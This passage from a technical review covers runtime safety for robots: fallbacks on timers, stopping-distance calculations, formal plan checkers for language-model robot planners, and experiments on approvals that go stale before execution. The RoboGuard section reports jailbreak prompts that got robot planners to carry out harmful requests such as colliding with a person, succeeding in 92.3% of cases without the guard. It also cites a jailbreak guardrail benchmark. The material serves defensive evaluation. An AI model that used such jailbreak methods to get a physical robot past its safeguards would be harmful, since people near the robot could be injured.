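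This works only if the reference is safe to hold indefinitely. If the tote robot's reference is a position four metres ahead and the checker answers late, the robot drives four metres and stops. If the reference is a speed of 1.5 metres per second, holding it eventually drives the robot into a wall, so zero is the only admissible forward speed in an aisle that ends. The humanoid controller in *HALO* also holds its last motion command, but this protects a robot only if someone has verified that the command is safe to hold.

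The standard theory also deals with fixed constraints, such as walls and joint limits. For people walking through the aisle, the governor would need a forecast of their positions, and a reference that was admissible a second ago might no longer be.

### When an approval arrives late

The induction requires the local component to have the complete fallback in its own memory before the approved movement begins, because fetching it would depend on a network connection that may have failed. If the countdown ends without a new approval, the component must start the fallback without asking the checker or the planner.

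If an approval arrives after its handover point, the local component has to discard it, because the robot has already left the state from which the checker verified the plan, perhaps by starting to brake. The planner then has to resubmit the movement, and the checker has to test it from the robot's new state. The local component can recognise a late approval by comparing the handover point with its own cycle count, so the two computers' clocks don't have to agree.

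Stopping is not always safe either. In *Planning to Stop*, Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026) certify motions of ground robots that must stop inside a small target area. They note that withholding a new command preserves safety only when the robot's current state has a valid stop. A checker that starts refusing commands to a robot already moving on an unverified plan therefore cannot guarantee that the robot will stay safe. *Planning to Stop* also counts an emergency stop before the target as an abort, even when the stop is safe. A log should record safety and task completion separately, since a robot that safely aborts half its deliveries is still not very useful.

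A strict requirement for a verified stop can leave many tasks unsolved. The planner GeoDiff had up to 15 seconds per task and had to guarantee a stop within 5 centimetres of the target. It certified 61 of 139 tasks taken from building floor plans, compared with 44 for a simpler version of the method. Another planner found routes for 119 of the tasks, but only 13 passed verification after conversion into GeoDiff's format. The rejected routes may still have been safe, since a rejection means only that the verifier could not prove a route safe in the time available.

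### The local component has to meet its deadline

In Desai and colleagues' own tests, a simulated drone crashed when the local component was late. They flew it for 104 hours, over about 1,500 kilometres. The trusted controller took over and prevented a possible failure 109 times, but the drone crashed 34 times. In each crash, the decision module had switched correctly, but the operating system failed to run the trusted controller in time. If the crashes are counted separately from the 109 prevented failures, as the descriptions suggest, nearly a quarter of the interventions failed.

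The proof assumes that the trusted controller runs at least once every Δ. It did not do so in these crashes, so they do not contradict the proof. Desai and colleagues used ordinary operating-system timers, and they believe that a real-time operating system would have avoided the crashes. That seems likely, although they did not repeat the test on one.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) builds the separation into the computer with a hypervisor, software that divides one machine into isolated virtual ones. The hypervisor runs two systems on a single chip. The neural network runs under an ordinary operating system such as Linux, which the paper treats as untrustworthy in both its timing and its results. The other system handles the sensors and motors, contains the monitor and backup controller, and can run a real-time operating system.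 When the network misses a deadline, the monitor can switch to the backup. A pre-execution checker would fit on the untrusted side of this design, next to the network.

Recent timing measurements of a Simplex decision module are much more encouraging than SOTER's crashes, but they do not prove that the module will always meet its deadline. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) timed 81,749 decisions on a wheeled delivery robot with a control period of 50 milliseconds. The decisions took 0.0281 milliseconds on average. The slowest took 4.13 milliseconds, which is about 147 times the mean but less than a tenth of the control period.

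But 81,749 periods of 50 milliseconds last only about 68 minutes. A delay that occurs once a week would probably not appear in such a sample, yet a fleet of robots would encounter it regularly. The paper calls for a formal timing analysis to explain the gap between the mean and the worst case. The figures also cover only the decision, whereas the SOTER crashes happened after the decision.

### Disturbances have to stay within known limits

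A fallback is verified using a model of the robot. The real robot can leave the modeled path because wheels slip, motors respond late and floors slope, so it needs a margin. *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2025) replaces the single fallback path with a tube around it, and a correcting controller keeps the robot inside the tube. The checker then requires the whole tube to be safe. The robot is guaranteed to stay inside only if disturbances stay within the assumed limit. When that limit is on the distance between the planned and actual paths, engineers call it a tracking-error bound.

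The 2026 delivery robot experiment shows how much a model can differ from the real robot. Jäger and colleagues required the robot to stay within one metre of its path and injected faults that steered it away. In a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, predicting one control period ahead kept the robot within the limit, with a largest deviation of 0.98 metres in 4,000 runs. With the same one-period prediction, the real robot exceeded the limit in every configuration, with maximum deviations between 5.4 and 11.4 metres.

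The remedy was to look further ahead and switch earlier. With a prediction of ten periods, or half a second, each of the two fallback controllers kept the robot within the limit when used alone, but a version that could switch between them still exceeded it three times. With 15 periods, the largest deviation was below 0.69 metres in all configurations. Jäger and colleagues found these numbers by trial and would like to replace them with limits derived from wheel slip and motor delay. Until someone does, the proof covers only the model, and the evidence from tests is limited to this robot on these paths.

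The evidence about the surroundings must also stay valid. Zheng, Zhang and Liu assume that the map marks at least all the space that is occupied, and that this remains true until the robot has stopped. Computing, driving and braking must therefore all finish while the observation is still reliable. If an observation of the aisle is reliable for three seconds, the check takes two seconds and stopping takes half a second, the robot may drive for only half a second before braking. A 15-second computation can make sense when the obstacles are walls on a floor plan, but hardly when they are people walking about.

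### How much room the stop needs

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, has a formula for the distance at which a robot must begin to react to a person. The formula adds up everything that the person and the robot can cover before the robot stands still. For constant speeds and constant braking, and without the allowances for measurement errors and for a hand reaching past the sensor, it is

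S = v_h · (T_r + T_s) + v_r · T_r + v_r² / (2a).

Here v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, a the braking rate, T_r the reaction time from the sensor reading until the brakes engage, and T_s the braking time. The person keeps walking towards the robot during both the reaction and the braking.

The specification was written for robot arms, but the same calculation applies to the tote robot. The robot drives at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared, so its stopping time, T_s, is half a second. The person walks at 1.6 metres per second.

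| Reaction time | Person's movement | Robot's movement before braking | Braking distance | Clearance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms (local stop) | 0.83 m | 0.03 m | 0.38 m | about 1.2 m |
| 0.5 s (stop depends on the checker) | 1.60 m | 0.75 m | 0.38 m | about 2.7 m |
| 1 s (same checker, twice as slow) | 2.40 m | 1.50 m | 0.38 m | about 4.3 m |

Each additional second of reaction time adds 3.1 metres to the required clearance, because the combined speed of the robot and person is 3.1 metres per second. T_r has to be the longest possible reaction time, so a checker that usually responds in 6 milliseconds but sometimes takes a second needs the clearance in the last row.

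A fallback on a timer makes a late answer safe, but the required clearance is still more than 1.2 metres. Suppose an approval expires half a second after the sensor reading, and the robot then brakes automatically. A person the sensor detected 2.7 metres away is safe, whatever happens to the checker. Someone 2 metres away may not be, because the timer cannot detect people and the robot keeps driving for the full half second.

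The approval has to last even longer if the robot is to drive without interruption. When each check takes half a second and the next begins as soon as the last one ends, a new answer arrives one second after the reading behind the old approval. The old approval must therefore cover that whole second, which again requires 4.3 metres. To get down to 1.2 metres, the robot needs a sensor that detects the person and triggers the brakes locally, without waiting for the checker or the timer.

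### When stopping is dangerous

All the calculations above assume that a robot at rest is safe. The definitions of Kim, Menon and colleagues require a fallback to end in a set of safe states that the robot can remain in, and standing still does not always qualify.

Braking may tip over a load that the robot is carrying. A box starts to tip when the braking rate divided by gravity exceeds half its depth divided by the height of its centre of gravity. At 3 metres per second squared, a box 30 centimetres deep starts to tip if its centre of gravity is more than about 49 centimetres above the surface it stands on. The robot could brake at 1 metre per second squared instead, but it would then take 1.5 seconds to stop, and the clearance with the 20-millisecond local stop would rise from 1.2 to about 3.6 metres. The checker therefore needs information about the load before it can verify a fallback.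 A robot arm holding a heavy part has a similar problem, since its grip must not open when the motion stops.

A balancing robot cannot stop by switching off its motors. One of Nesti and colleagues' test systems was an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it, and their safety requirement was that the pole stay upright. The fallback is a second balancing controller, which has to take over while the pole is still within that controller's region of attraction, the range of states from which it can restore balance. A humanoid robot similarly needs active balancing, and in mid-stride it may have to finish the step before it can stand. The tote robot's local component has to work for only half a second, after which the brakes hold by themselves, but a humanoid's has to meet its deadline in every cycle for as long as the robot stands.

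For a drone, the fallback is usually a landing, which needs energy. SOTER's decision module starts the landing when two more periods at maximum power consumption could leave too little charge to descend from the greatest height the drone has reached. A checker that approved each flight separately, without keeping this reserve, could approve one that leaves the drone with too little charge to land.

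A car that brakes to a halt in a live traffic lane may be hit from behind. Steering to the shoulder is a better fallback, but it takes longer than braking, and the local component must track and predict traffic in the neighbouring lane within fixed deadlines. That component then begins to resemble the driving system it was meant to back up and becomes much harder to verify. If there is no shoulder, the checker may have to refuse to let the car onto the road, because the car may have no safe fallback once it is there.

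## Tests of plan checkers on unsafe robot plans

A fallback protects against a late answer from the checker, but not against a wrong one. If a checker promptly approves a plan to hand a hot pan to a small child, the robot will carry it out even if its brakes work perfectly. Several groups have therefore tested how often checkers catch unsafe plans. Their results bear on the first of the three claims about a delivery, that the action complied with the policy when the checker approved it.

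### From English rules to formulas

The Safety Chip is an early checker of this kind (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2024, *Plug in the Safety Chip*). A person writes rules in English, for example that the robot must close the fridge if it has opened it. A language model translates each rule into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, and an expert corrects the translation. Software then turns the formulas into an automaton, a set of states with permitted moves between them. Before each action, the checker works out which state the automaton would enter. If the rules could no longer be satisfied from that state, the checker blocks the action, explains which rule it would break, and asks the planner for another.

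Yang and colleagues tested the Safety Chip on 20 simulated household tasks with one to five rules each. When GPT-4 planned with the rules in its prompt, it followed them in 56% of runs. With the Safety Chip and formulas checked by an expert, it followed them in every run and completed 98% of the tasks.

The perfect score is close to true by definition, because a run counted as safe if the robot never entered a state that the automaton forbids, and the same automaton did the blocking. In the runs without an expert, which are more informative, compliance fell to 84% for rules about the order in which the robot visits rooms and to 94% for rules about handling objects, presumably because the model had mistranslated some of the rules.

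On a four-legged Spot robot with up to ten rules per task, compliance was again 100%, compared with 34% for a planner that had the rules only in its prompt. With more than five rules, that planner never complied. For this test, Yang and colleagues assumed that the rules had been translated correctly into formulas and that nothing mechanical failed.

### Fitting general rules to a scene

The Safety Chip needs a person to write specific rules for each site, while RoboGuard starts from general ones. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) gave RoboGuard three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and stay away from hazardous areas.

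A language model then works out what these rules mean in the robot's current surroundings. Its input is the rules, a description of the robot's commands, and the robot's map, a graph of regions and objects with links that show what the robot can reach from where. It does not receive the user's request, so a manipulative request cannot influence it directly. In one example the map contains a person, a drill and a doorway, and the model writes three formulas:

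- `G(!goto(person_1))`: the robot never goes to the person, because it might collide with them.
- `G(!inspect(drill_1))`: the robot never inspects the drill, because a drill could hurt someone.
- `G(goto(doorway_1) -> F(!goto(doorway_1)))`: if the robot goes to the doorway, it must later do something else, so that it does not block the way.

Here G means "at every step", F means "at this step or some later one", and the exclamation mark means "not". The third formula is weaker than the reason the model generated for it, that the robot must leave the doorway immediately. F sets no time limit, so the robot could wait there for several minutes and still comply.

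RoboGuard's second stage uses no language model. It rewrites the proposed plan in the same vocabulary and runs it through an automaton built from the formulas. If the automaton accepts the plan, RoboGuard sends it to the robot. Otherwise, RoboGuard withholds the plan and returns the safety formulas.

Since this comparison is exact, any unsafe plan that gets through points to a fault in the formulas. Ravichandran and colleagues tested this by changing only how the model writes them. When the model wrote the formulas without first reasoning step by step, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. When they also used more random sampling, the share reached 25.7%.

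The main test of RoboGuard used seven harmful behaviours, such as colliding with a person or blocking an emergency exit, each worded in ten ways. Running the 70 requests in three kinds of simulated site gave 210 trials per method of attack. The strongest attack used prompts written to get around the planner's own refusals. With these prompts, 92.3% of the harmful requests succeeded without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. When the attacker could also read RoboGuard's internal state and the map, 5.2% succeeded. The planner completed every safe task with and without RoboGuard. On a wheeled robot, all 35 harmful requests succeeded without RoboGuard and none with it.

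The 92% was measured under deliberate misuse. The same planner complied with only 1.25% of harmful requests when they were stated plainly. RoboGuard's figures are therefore good evidence about such attacks but provide little evidence about ordinary planning mistakes, which are probably the more common problem in a warehouse.

### Judging a command before there is a plan

RoboGuard did much worse when another group tested it on less obvious hazards. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* compares it with SafeGate, a checker that judges the command first and the plan afterwards. SafeGate works in six stages:

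1. A language model looks for hazards in the task itself, in the surroundings and in what it knows about the person served. It sorts them into physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards, and lists the facts it is missing. A consequential hazard is one that remains after an action has gone well, such as a box left where someone may trip over it.
2. The software matches each hazard to a template from a library that people have written. The template contains conditions that prevent the hazard.
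3. Fixed rules authorize, defer or reject the command. A severe hazard that no condition can prevent leads to rejection, and a hazard without a template leads to deferral.
4. For an authorized command, the software combines the conditions into a contract, and a planner writes a plan under it.
5. A verifier tests the plan against the contract with Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can hold together.
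6. While the robot works, a monitor tests the contract again before and after each action and halts the robot if a condition fails.

The developers tested the first three stages on 230 commands, having labelled 83 of them safe and 100 unsafe. SELP, in the table below, is another checker that translates instructions into temporal logic. The two general-purpose models received the same information in a single prompt.

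| Checker | Safe commands authorized (of 83) | Unsafe commands authorized (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 77 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 0 |
| SELP | 71 | 26 |
| RoboGuard | 62 | 39 |

SafeGate clearly did best on these commands, but a result of 0 out of 100 is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 3%. Its developers also put together the benchmark and the first hazard templates, which may have favoured it.

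The remaining commands were ambiguous. One was to bring the bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom, with no information about the type of bottle or its contents. The benchmark defines asking for clarification as the right response to such commands. SafeGate asked in 28.3% of these cases and GPT-4o in 91.3%. SafeGate's developers describe it as selective because it settles some ambiguous commands by reasoning, but GPT-4o's caution seems preferable when the robot might be carrying something dangerous, such as bleach.

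They also ran 30 scenarios in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms. The danger came from a combination of individually harmless elements in ten scenarios, from missing information in another ten, and from the state the robot would leave behind in the remaining ten. SafeGate blocked all 30, and RoboGuard authorized 28. But every scenario was hazardous, so a checker that refused everything would have matched SafeGate's score.

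The 230 commands went through only SafeGate's first three stages, so none of these numbers measures how well it checks a plan. The developers ran the later stages on a physical robot and found the monitor useful and the templates effective, but they give no success rates.

### Executing a plan symbolically

The fifth stage uses symbolic execution, in which the verifier calculates the effect of each action on a description of the scene without moving the robot. It tests three kinds of condition: invariants, which must hold in every state; guards, which must hold in the state just before a particular type of action; and abort conditions, which describe dangers that must never arise.

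Suppose a kitchen robot has to take a hot pan from the hob to the dining table, where a child is sitting. The planner proposes three actions: pick up the pan, drive to the table, put the pan down. The contract contains one invariant and one guard:

- **Invariant:** while the robot holds something hot, no child is within 1 metre of it.
- **Guard on putting down:** if the object is hot, the surface must be heatproof.

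The verifier starts from the recorded scene and calculates the state after each action.

| State | Robot is at | Robot holds | Distance to child | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | hob | nothing | 3 m | holds |
| After picking up the pan | hob | hot pan | 3 m | holds |
| After driving to the table | table | hot pan | 0.5 m | fails |
| After putting the pan down | table | nothing | 0.5 m | holds |

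The plan fails the invariant once the robot reaches the table. The guard applies to the third action, so the verifier tests it in the state before that action, when the robot is at the table with the pan still in its gripper. If the table is bare wood, the guard fails too. The verifier reports the failed step and condition, and the planner tries again. A new plan might take the pan to a steel counter 2 metres from the child, which would satisfy both conditions. If a set number of repairs all fail, SafeGate rejects the command.

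In the last row, the invariant holds again even though a hot pan now stands half a metre from the child, because the rule covers only what the robot is holding. To prevent this, the engineer would have to forbid any hot object within a metre of a child, whoever put it there.

The distances in the table are also predictions, based on where the child was sitting when the robot recorded the scene. The monitor in the sixth stage can correct them, but it tests conditions only between actions. If the drive to the counter takes ten seconds, the child can get up and reach the pan before the next test.

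### Blocking actions that cannot work

A much simpler checker, described in *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026), tests only whether each action is possible in the order proposed. It is about 250 lines of Python and uses no language model. It records where the robot has arrived and what it has found, picked up, opened or switched on. The robot can pick something up only if it has found an object and its gripper is empty, and it can put something into a container only if the container is open. When an action breaks a rule, the planner receives the specific reason and rewrites only the part of the plan that failed.

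Bui and colleagues tested the checker on 38 household tasks in AI2-THOR, using plans from four language models, and it blocked 206 actions that broke a precondition. They measured the benefit by the share of steps that the simulator accepted, which is a fair test because the checker has no access to that result. The share rose by 10.7 percentage points for a planner that writes its whole plan at once, the only statistically significant gain. The increase was 8.1 points for a planner that reasons step by step, 4.1 points for one that divides the task into subgoals, and 1.6 points for their own planner, which already uses the same rules internally.

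This pattern makes sense because a checker can help only a planner that makes the mistakes the checker checks for. In a separate benchmark of 305 household tasks, the rules raised the share of executable plans by almost 4 percentage points for the two smaller models and lowered it by 1.5 points for the largest. They did not change how often the plans achieved their goals. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the benefit for a robot with a stronger planner may be slight.

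Bui and colleagues call the blocked actions unsafe. Their typical example is a plan to take a potato out of a closed fridge. Blocking that action has some safety value, because a real arm might ram the fridge door, but the experiment measured failed steps, not harm. The plan to carry the hot pan to the child's table would pass every rule, because the robot has found the pan, its gripper is empty when it picks the pan up, and it reaches the table before putting the pan down.

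A checker can also apply such rules while a model is still planning. *SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) pauses a reasoning model at words like "wait" or "alternatively", has it write down its plan so far, and passes this to a formal verifier. If the plan breaks a rule, the model receives feedback on which step failed. If the plan is valid and reaches the goal, the model stops planning. On 500 standard planning problems, this raised the largest model's success rate from 82.8% to 93.2%.

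Stopping at the first valid plan helps because models sometimes discard a good one. In one of the five problem types, 84% of the largest model's failures came after it had produced a valid plan. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 500 problems. Such a program seems the better choice where one is readily available, but Xu and colleagues are aiming at tasks where none is.

### When the rules or the recorded scene are wrong

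Each of these checkers compares a plan with a description of the world, so its result can be no better than that description. Xu and colleagues state that their guarantee is relative to the task specification they supply and assumes that the verifier works correctly. It does not cover a misunderstood task, anything missing from the symbolic model, or failures in perception and physical execution.

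Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of research on robots that handle objects: "specification-relative correctness is not the same as embodied safety". A verified plan may rest on an outdated view of the scene, leave out contact forces, or require a movement the arm cannot make. For example, a cabinet door may look accessible on the robot's map but be jammed.

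Some of these errors are hard to notice because the checker logs the same approval it would give a safe plan. Suppose the robot's map does not record that the pan is hot. The invariant applies only while the robot holds something hot, so every plan satisfies it, including one that takes the pan to the child. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. Kim, Park and colleagues warn that a formally valid plan can miss the user's intention in this way.

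RoboGuard has the same weakness with people. In one run, Ravichandran and colleagues told the wheeled robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard had no formula about people and let the robot explore. When the robot detected someone and added them to the map, RoboGuard wrote a new formula and blocked the approach. This worked because the robot detected the person in time. If its camera misses someone, no formula protects them. Ravichandran and colleagues list an accurate, up-to-date map among their method's requirements.

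Rules can also be too strict. If they contradict each other or the task, no plan passes. This is usually the less dangerous error, provided the robot can stop safely. In three tests with rules that contradicted the task, the Safety Chip aborted without entering a forbidden state, while the planners without it broke the rules.

The experiments are reasonable evidence that a checker lets fewer rule-breaking plans reach the robot, at least for hazards like those in the tests. They provide almost no evidence about physical safety, because none measured contact forces or stopping distances, and most model driving as a jump from one named place to another, without examining the route.

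### Hazards that speed and force limits miss

Despite these weaknesses, plan checkers still have a role, because the certified safety functions near the motors cannot detect some hazards. A robot can hand a hot pan to a child slowly and gently, stop at the first touch, and still burn the child without exceeding any limit on speed or force. Those limits do not account for the pan's temperature or the person's age.

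*RoboSafe* (2025) tests a checker on hazards that depend on which objects are involved. In one task the robot has to pour water on a laptop that is switched on, and in another it has to put a fork in a microwave and start the microwave. The arm would move in much the same way to pour water into a glass or heat a bowl of soup, so a function that monitors only the motion has no basis for allowing the safe tasks and stopping the dangerous ones.

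A stricter physical limit, such as a ban on handing anything to a person, could rule out some of these cases, but it would also stop the robot from bringing anyone a cup of coffee. Whether the robot should bring the coffee depends on facts about the people involved. One of SafeGate's example commands is to bring hot coffee to the user's daughter, which is dangerous if she is a young child. SafeGate's first stage looks for missing facts, such as her age, and the system asks the user about any that are critical.

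This is the best argument for having a checker above the controller, and it also suggests which facts to give the checker. The daughter's age does not change during a delivery, and a pan takes minutes to cool, so an approval based on such facts can still be valid several seconds later. The distance between the pan and the child can change within a second, so that part of the contract needs a sensor and a stop near the motors.

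### How long the checks take

Judging what a command means is also the slow part of checking. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured how much time several checkers added to a safe task, not counting time spent in the planner or the simulator.

| Checker | How it decides | Mean time added per task |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | matches text and states against fixed rules | 0.00 s |
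| Llama Guard and EM-BGuard | one call to a specially trained model per check | 0.12 to 0.60 s |
| RoboGuard | a language model writes formulas for the scene | 7.59 s |
| MADRA | several models debate the instruction | 9.72 s |
| RoboSafe | a language model reasons about every action | 22.81 s |

Bui and colleagues' rules are fast, like AgentSpec's, taking a median of 0.008 milliseconds per plan on a small computer suitable for a robot. By contrast, Xu and colleagues' largest model took an average of 130 seconds to plan and check, though this was no slower than the 132 seconds it took without checks. But the slowest 5% of runs took more than 357 seconds with checks, compared with 276 without, because some plans needed repeated correction.

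These delays matter if the robot records the scene only once, at the beginning. At the rate assumed earlier for the tote robot, one relevant change a minute, the probability of at least one change is about 89% in 130 seconds. It is about 12% in RoboGuard's 7.59 seconds, if all of that time goes into a single check.

RoboGuard could shorten the delay by running its two stages at different times. The language model could write the formulas whenever the map changes, before the planner proposes an action, and the fast comparison could run just before the release. But if a child walked into the kitchen, the robot would still have to wait several seconds for a formula that mentions the child.

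## Experiments on approvals that expire before execution

The tests of plan checkers measured how often approvals were correct when given. Other experiments start with a correct approval, change the conditions before the action begins, and count how often the action still goes ahead. They bear on the second claim about a delivery, that it still complied with the policy when it took effect.

### Pausing a conveyor after the approval

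D'Agati and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments. They used a command that restarts a conveyor and is valid only while the production line is in running mode. A test program submitted the command and paused the line at a chosen moment, as an operator would. The researchers decided before each trial whether the command should be sent, so the scoring did not depend on the checker's verdict. They also submitted commands without a pause, because otherwise a checker that refused everything would have scored perfectly.

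In the simplest version, the pause came before the last check. A system with no check and one that only limited a command's age both released all 100 outdated commands. A checker that read the line's current state released none. But when the request didn't require the line to be running, the same checker released the command after every pause. Only a mandatory condition set by the operator prevented this.

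In a harder version, the pause could come too late for the checker to detect it. An emulated controller maintained the line's state, ran a cycle every 10 milliseconds and reported each change to the store that the checker reads. The test program paused the line at the controller up to 200 milliseconds after submitting the command, and in some trials resumed it shortly afterwards. D'Agati and colleagues compared three ways of sending an approved command to the controller: with no further test, with an interlock, and as a version-conditional command, which the controller executes only if its version number still matches the one the checker read.

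| Test in the controller | Pause only: started on the paused line | Pause and resume: started during the pause | Pause and resume: started after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 567 of 1,100 | 277 of 1,000 | 277 of 1,000 |
| Interlock | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 | 285 of 1,000 |
| Version-conditional command | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |

All valid commands still ran. Recording the authorization in an atomic commit made almost no difference. With that commit but no check by the controller itself, 569 of 1,100 commands started on a paused line.

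The zeros follow from the design, and D'Agati and colleagues treat these trials as conformance tests, which show only that the version number arrives intact and that valid commands still run. The failures are more informative. In the 285 interlock cases, the controller checked only the line's current state, and the line was running again.

The figure of 567 depends on when the test program paused the line, so it is not an accident rate. The experiment also involved no machinery. The researchers repeated it with OpenPLC, open-source software that acts as an industrial controller. Without a further test, about one in six commands acted on a paused line. With either test in the controller, none of 180 did. The "start" was again only a value written to a register, so the results cover the order of events in software but not the time a real motor takes to respond. D'Agati and colleagues say the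 next step is a trial with a physical controller and wired inputs and outputs.

### The unprotected interval on different networks

The most transferable result is the range of times, shown in the table, in which the checker missed at least half of the pauses.

| Set-up | Time to open a network connection | Pauses that usually escaped, measured from submission |
|---|---|---|
| Separate containers on one server | 1.2 ms | 6 to 16 ms |
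| Raspberry Pi and desktop computer over Wi-Fi | 6.6 ms | 20 to 40 ms |
| Server and desktop computer over a wide-area link | 62 ms | 160 ms to at least 200 ms, the longest delay tested |

Earlier pauses usually reached the store before the last check, and later ones came after the conveyor had started. On a slower network, the range begins later because the command takes longer to reach its last check, and it is wider because the controller's reports and the checker's replies both cross the network.

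If one relevant change occurs each minute, as assumed earlier for the tote robot, a 10-millisecond interval would affect about one command in 6,000, and a 40-millisecond interval about one in 1,500.

When the store itself held the relevant state, the interval between the last check and the release was shorter, with a median of 1 to 2 milliseconds on the containers and about 4 milliseconds on small embedded boards. None of the changes injected on the container set-up fell within that interval, so this experiment measured its length but not a failure rate.

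Version numbers also worked in the store. When the test program paused and resumed the line while a command waited for its last check, checkers without version numbers released all 250 commands, and checkers with a suitably narrow version released none. Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose program for evaluating access rules, also released every command without version numbers and none with them, so the protection comes from the version number, whichever program compares it.

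### Valid commands lost to broad versions

A checker can refuse almost all valid commands if its version number covers too much. One example is a global version number, which goes up with every update to the store. With the containers, a checker using a global version refused 12% of valid commands at 20 unrelated updates a second and 64% at 100. On a Raspberry Pi, where each check takes longer, it refused 99% at 100 updates a second.

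Narrowing the version to the values a command reads was enough to avoid refusing valid commands for a line that is either running or paused, but not for a sensor reading. D'Agati and colleagues replayed a recording from a hydraulic test rig and required the pressure to stay below a threshold. The pressure never crossed the threshold, but the reading changed with almost every report, so the checker refused 37% of the valid commands. With a predicate-truth version, it refused none because the condition stayed true throughout.

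The scope of the controller's own version number also matters. In one test, the controller owned three fast-changing variables besides the line's state. When a single version number covered the line's state and these variables, between 37% and 100% of valid commands failed to run, depending on the update rate. The controller refused none of 800 valid commands when the version number covered only the line's state. An engineer who gave the controller's check the wrong scope could easily conclude that the method does not work.

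Predicate-truth versions are the most precise, but they slow the store down when it has many conditions to re-evaluate. The median update took 2.3 milliseconds with 10 registered conditions. With 10,000, it took 206 milliseconds, which limited the store to about five updates a second. A faster data layout roughly halved that delay. While an update waits, the checker still reads the old state, so the unprotected interval grows again. D'Agati and colleagues measured this lag but not how many outdated commands it would let through.

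Age limits can also cause needless refusals. The checker refused valid commands when the network took longer to deliver them than the age limit allowed, so the limit has to be based on measured delays.

### How often a factory's state changes

D'Agati and colleagues studied how often an approval would expire in practice, using a production log from a job shop, a factory where different products take different routes between machines. They asked how often an idle machine would have started something else before a decision about it took effect.

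| When the decision is made | After 1 minute | After 5 minutes | After 30 minutes | After 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At a random time while the machine is idle | 0.13% | 0.58% | 3.0% | 5.4% |
| The same, leaving out idle periods over 8 hours | 0.97% | 3.9% | 19% | 32% |
| At the moment the machine becomes idle | 14% | 21% | 35% | 43% |

The timing of the decision matters a great deal. A decision made at a random moment usually falls in a long idle period, whereas a scheduler that reacts as soon as a machine becomes free competes with everyone else who wants it. A planner that reacts to events is probably closer to the last row.

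Most of these changes were also harmless. For decisions at random times, the machine's next step within an hour was a breakdown in only 0.06% of cases. The log cannot distinguish times less than a minute apart, so it gives no evidence about intervals of a few milliseconds. It is more relevant to plans that wait in a queue or for a person's confirmation.

The researchers then replayed a month of the log through the checkers, compressing 30 minutes of plant time into less than half a second. At that delay, 35 of about 2,000 decisions were out of date. Direct release let all 35 through, while their checker blocked them all, but with a global version it also refused 41 of the 1,963 valid decisions. The log comes from one plant, and D'Agati and colleagues do not expect the same rates elsewhere.

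### Why stop commands bypass the check

Refusing when in doubt is the wrong default for a stop command, because the conveyor keeps running. D'Agati and colleagues' checker refuses every start command if it cannot reach the store. If it treated stops the same way, a supervisor could not halt the line through the checker after the store crashed, when the line's state was unknown. Age limits on stops would cause a similar problem by blocking a stop that arrives two seconds late but is still worth carrying out.

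Their checker therefore approves any well-formed request for an ordinary stop, whatever its age or conditions, and does not make it wait for another command to the same machine. If several requests for one machine arrive together, the stop takes precedence.

The operator lists the types of action that count as stops, which skip every check. If the planner could decide what counts as a stop, it could label a restart as one and avoid the checks. The operator can still make mistakes by leaving out a stop, which then goes through the same checks as a start, or by including a restart, which then skips them.

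A stop bypasses the check and does not wait for an atomic commit, so it does not appear in the log of committed commands. An investigator who relied on that log alone would find a conveyor's restart but not the stop that followed, so the operator needs a separate record of stops.

Even a stop that goes through immediately can fail if an earlier restart is still waiting. D'Agati and colleagues held a restart at its last check for 40 milliseconds and sent a stop for the same machine up to 60 milliseconds after the restart. The restart went out after the stop in 238 of 330 trials, and in 245 of 330 with an atomic commit. This happened every time the stop arrived while the restart was waiting.

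Under a rule called a fence, the checker refuses any command decided before the most recent stop. With the fence in place, no restart went out after a stop in 330 trials of either kind, and all the valid commands in the control trials still went through. The fence works only if the checker successfully writes the time of the stop to the store, and it covers only commands handled by the same checker process. A second checker that controlled the same conveyor could still restart it.

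### Estimating when an approval expires

Shraga and colleagues studied approvals that expire because the system keeps changing on its own. They used five simulated systems, none of which was a robot: a wireless sensor network, a program that tunes a simulator of cloud computing, an online marketplace that repairs its own faults, an image-recognition service that switches between models, and a job dispatcher. Each system had to keep one measured quantity on the right side of a threshold, such as packet loss of no more than 10% in the sensor network.

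The researchers recorded runs of each system and took the actions that were acceptable when proposed. They tested each action against the state recorded eight simulation steps later. If the action was no longer acceptable, the approval had expired. Without an expiry rule, this happened to between 3.4% and 24.7% of approvals, depending on the system. With the Freshness-Bounded Shield, which combines the margin with the average of recent changes, this fell to between 0% and 1.8%.

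| Share of approvals that expired | Sensor network | Cloud tuning | Marketplace | Image recognition | Job dispatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expiry rule | 24.0% | 24.7% | 13.8% | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| Recent changes only | 23.9% | 24.0% | 8.9% | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| Margin only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both (the shield) | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 0% | 0.6% |

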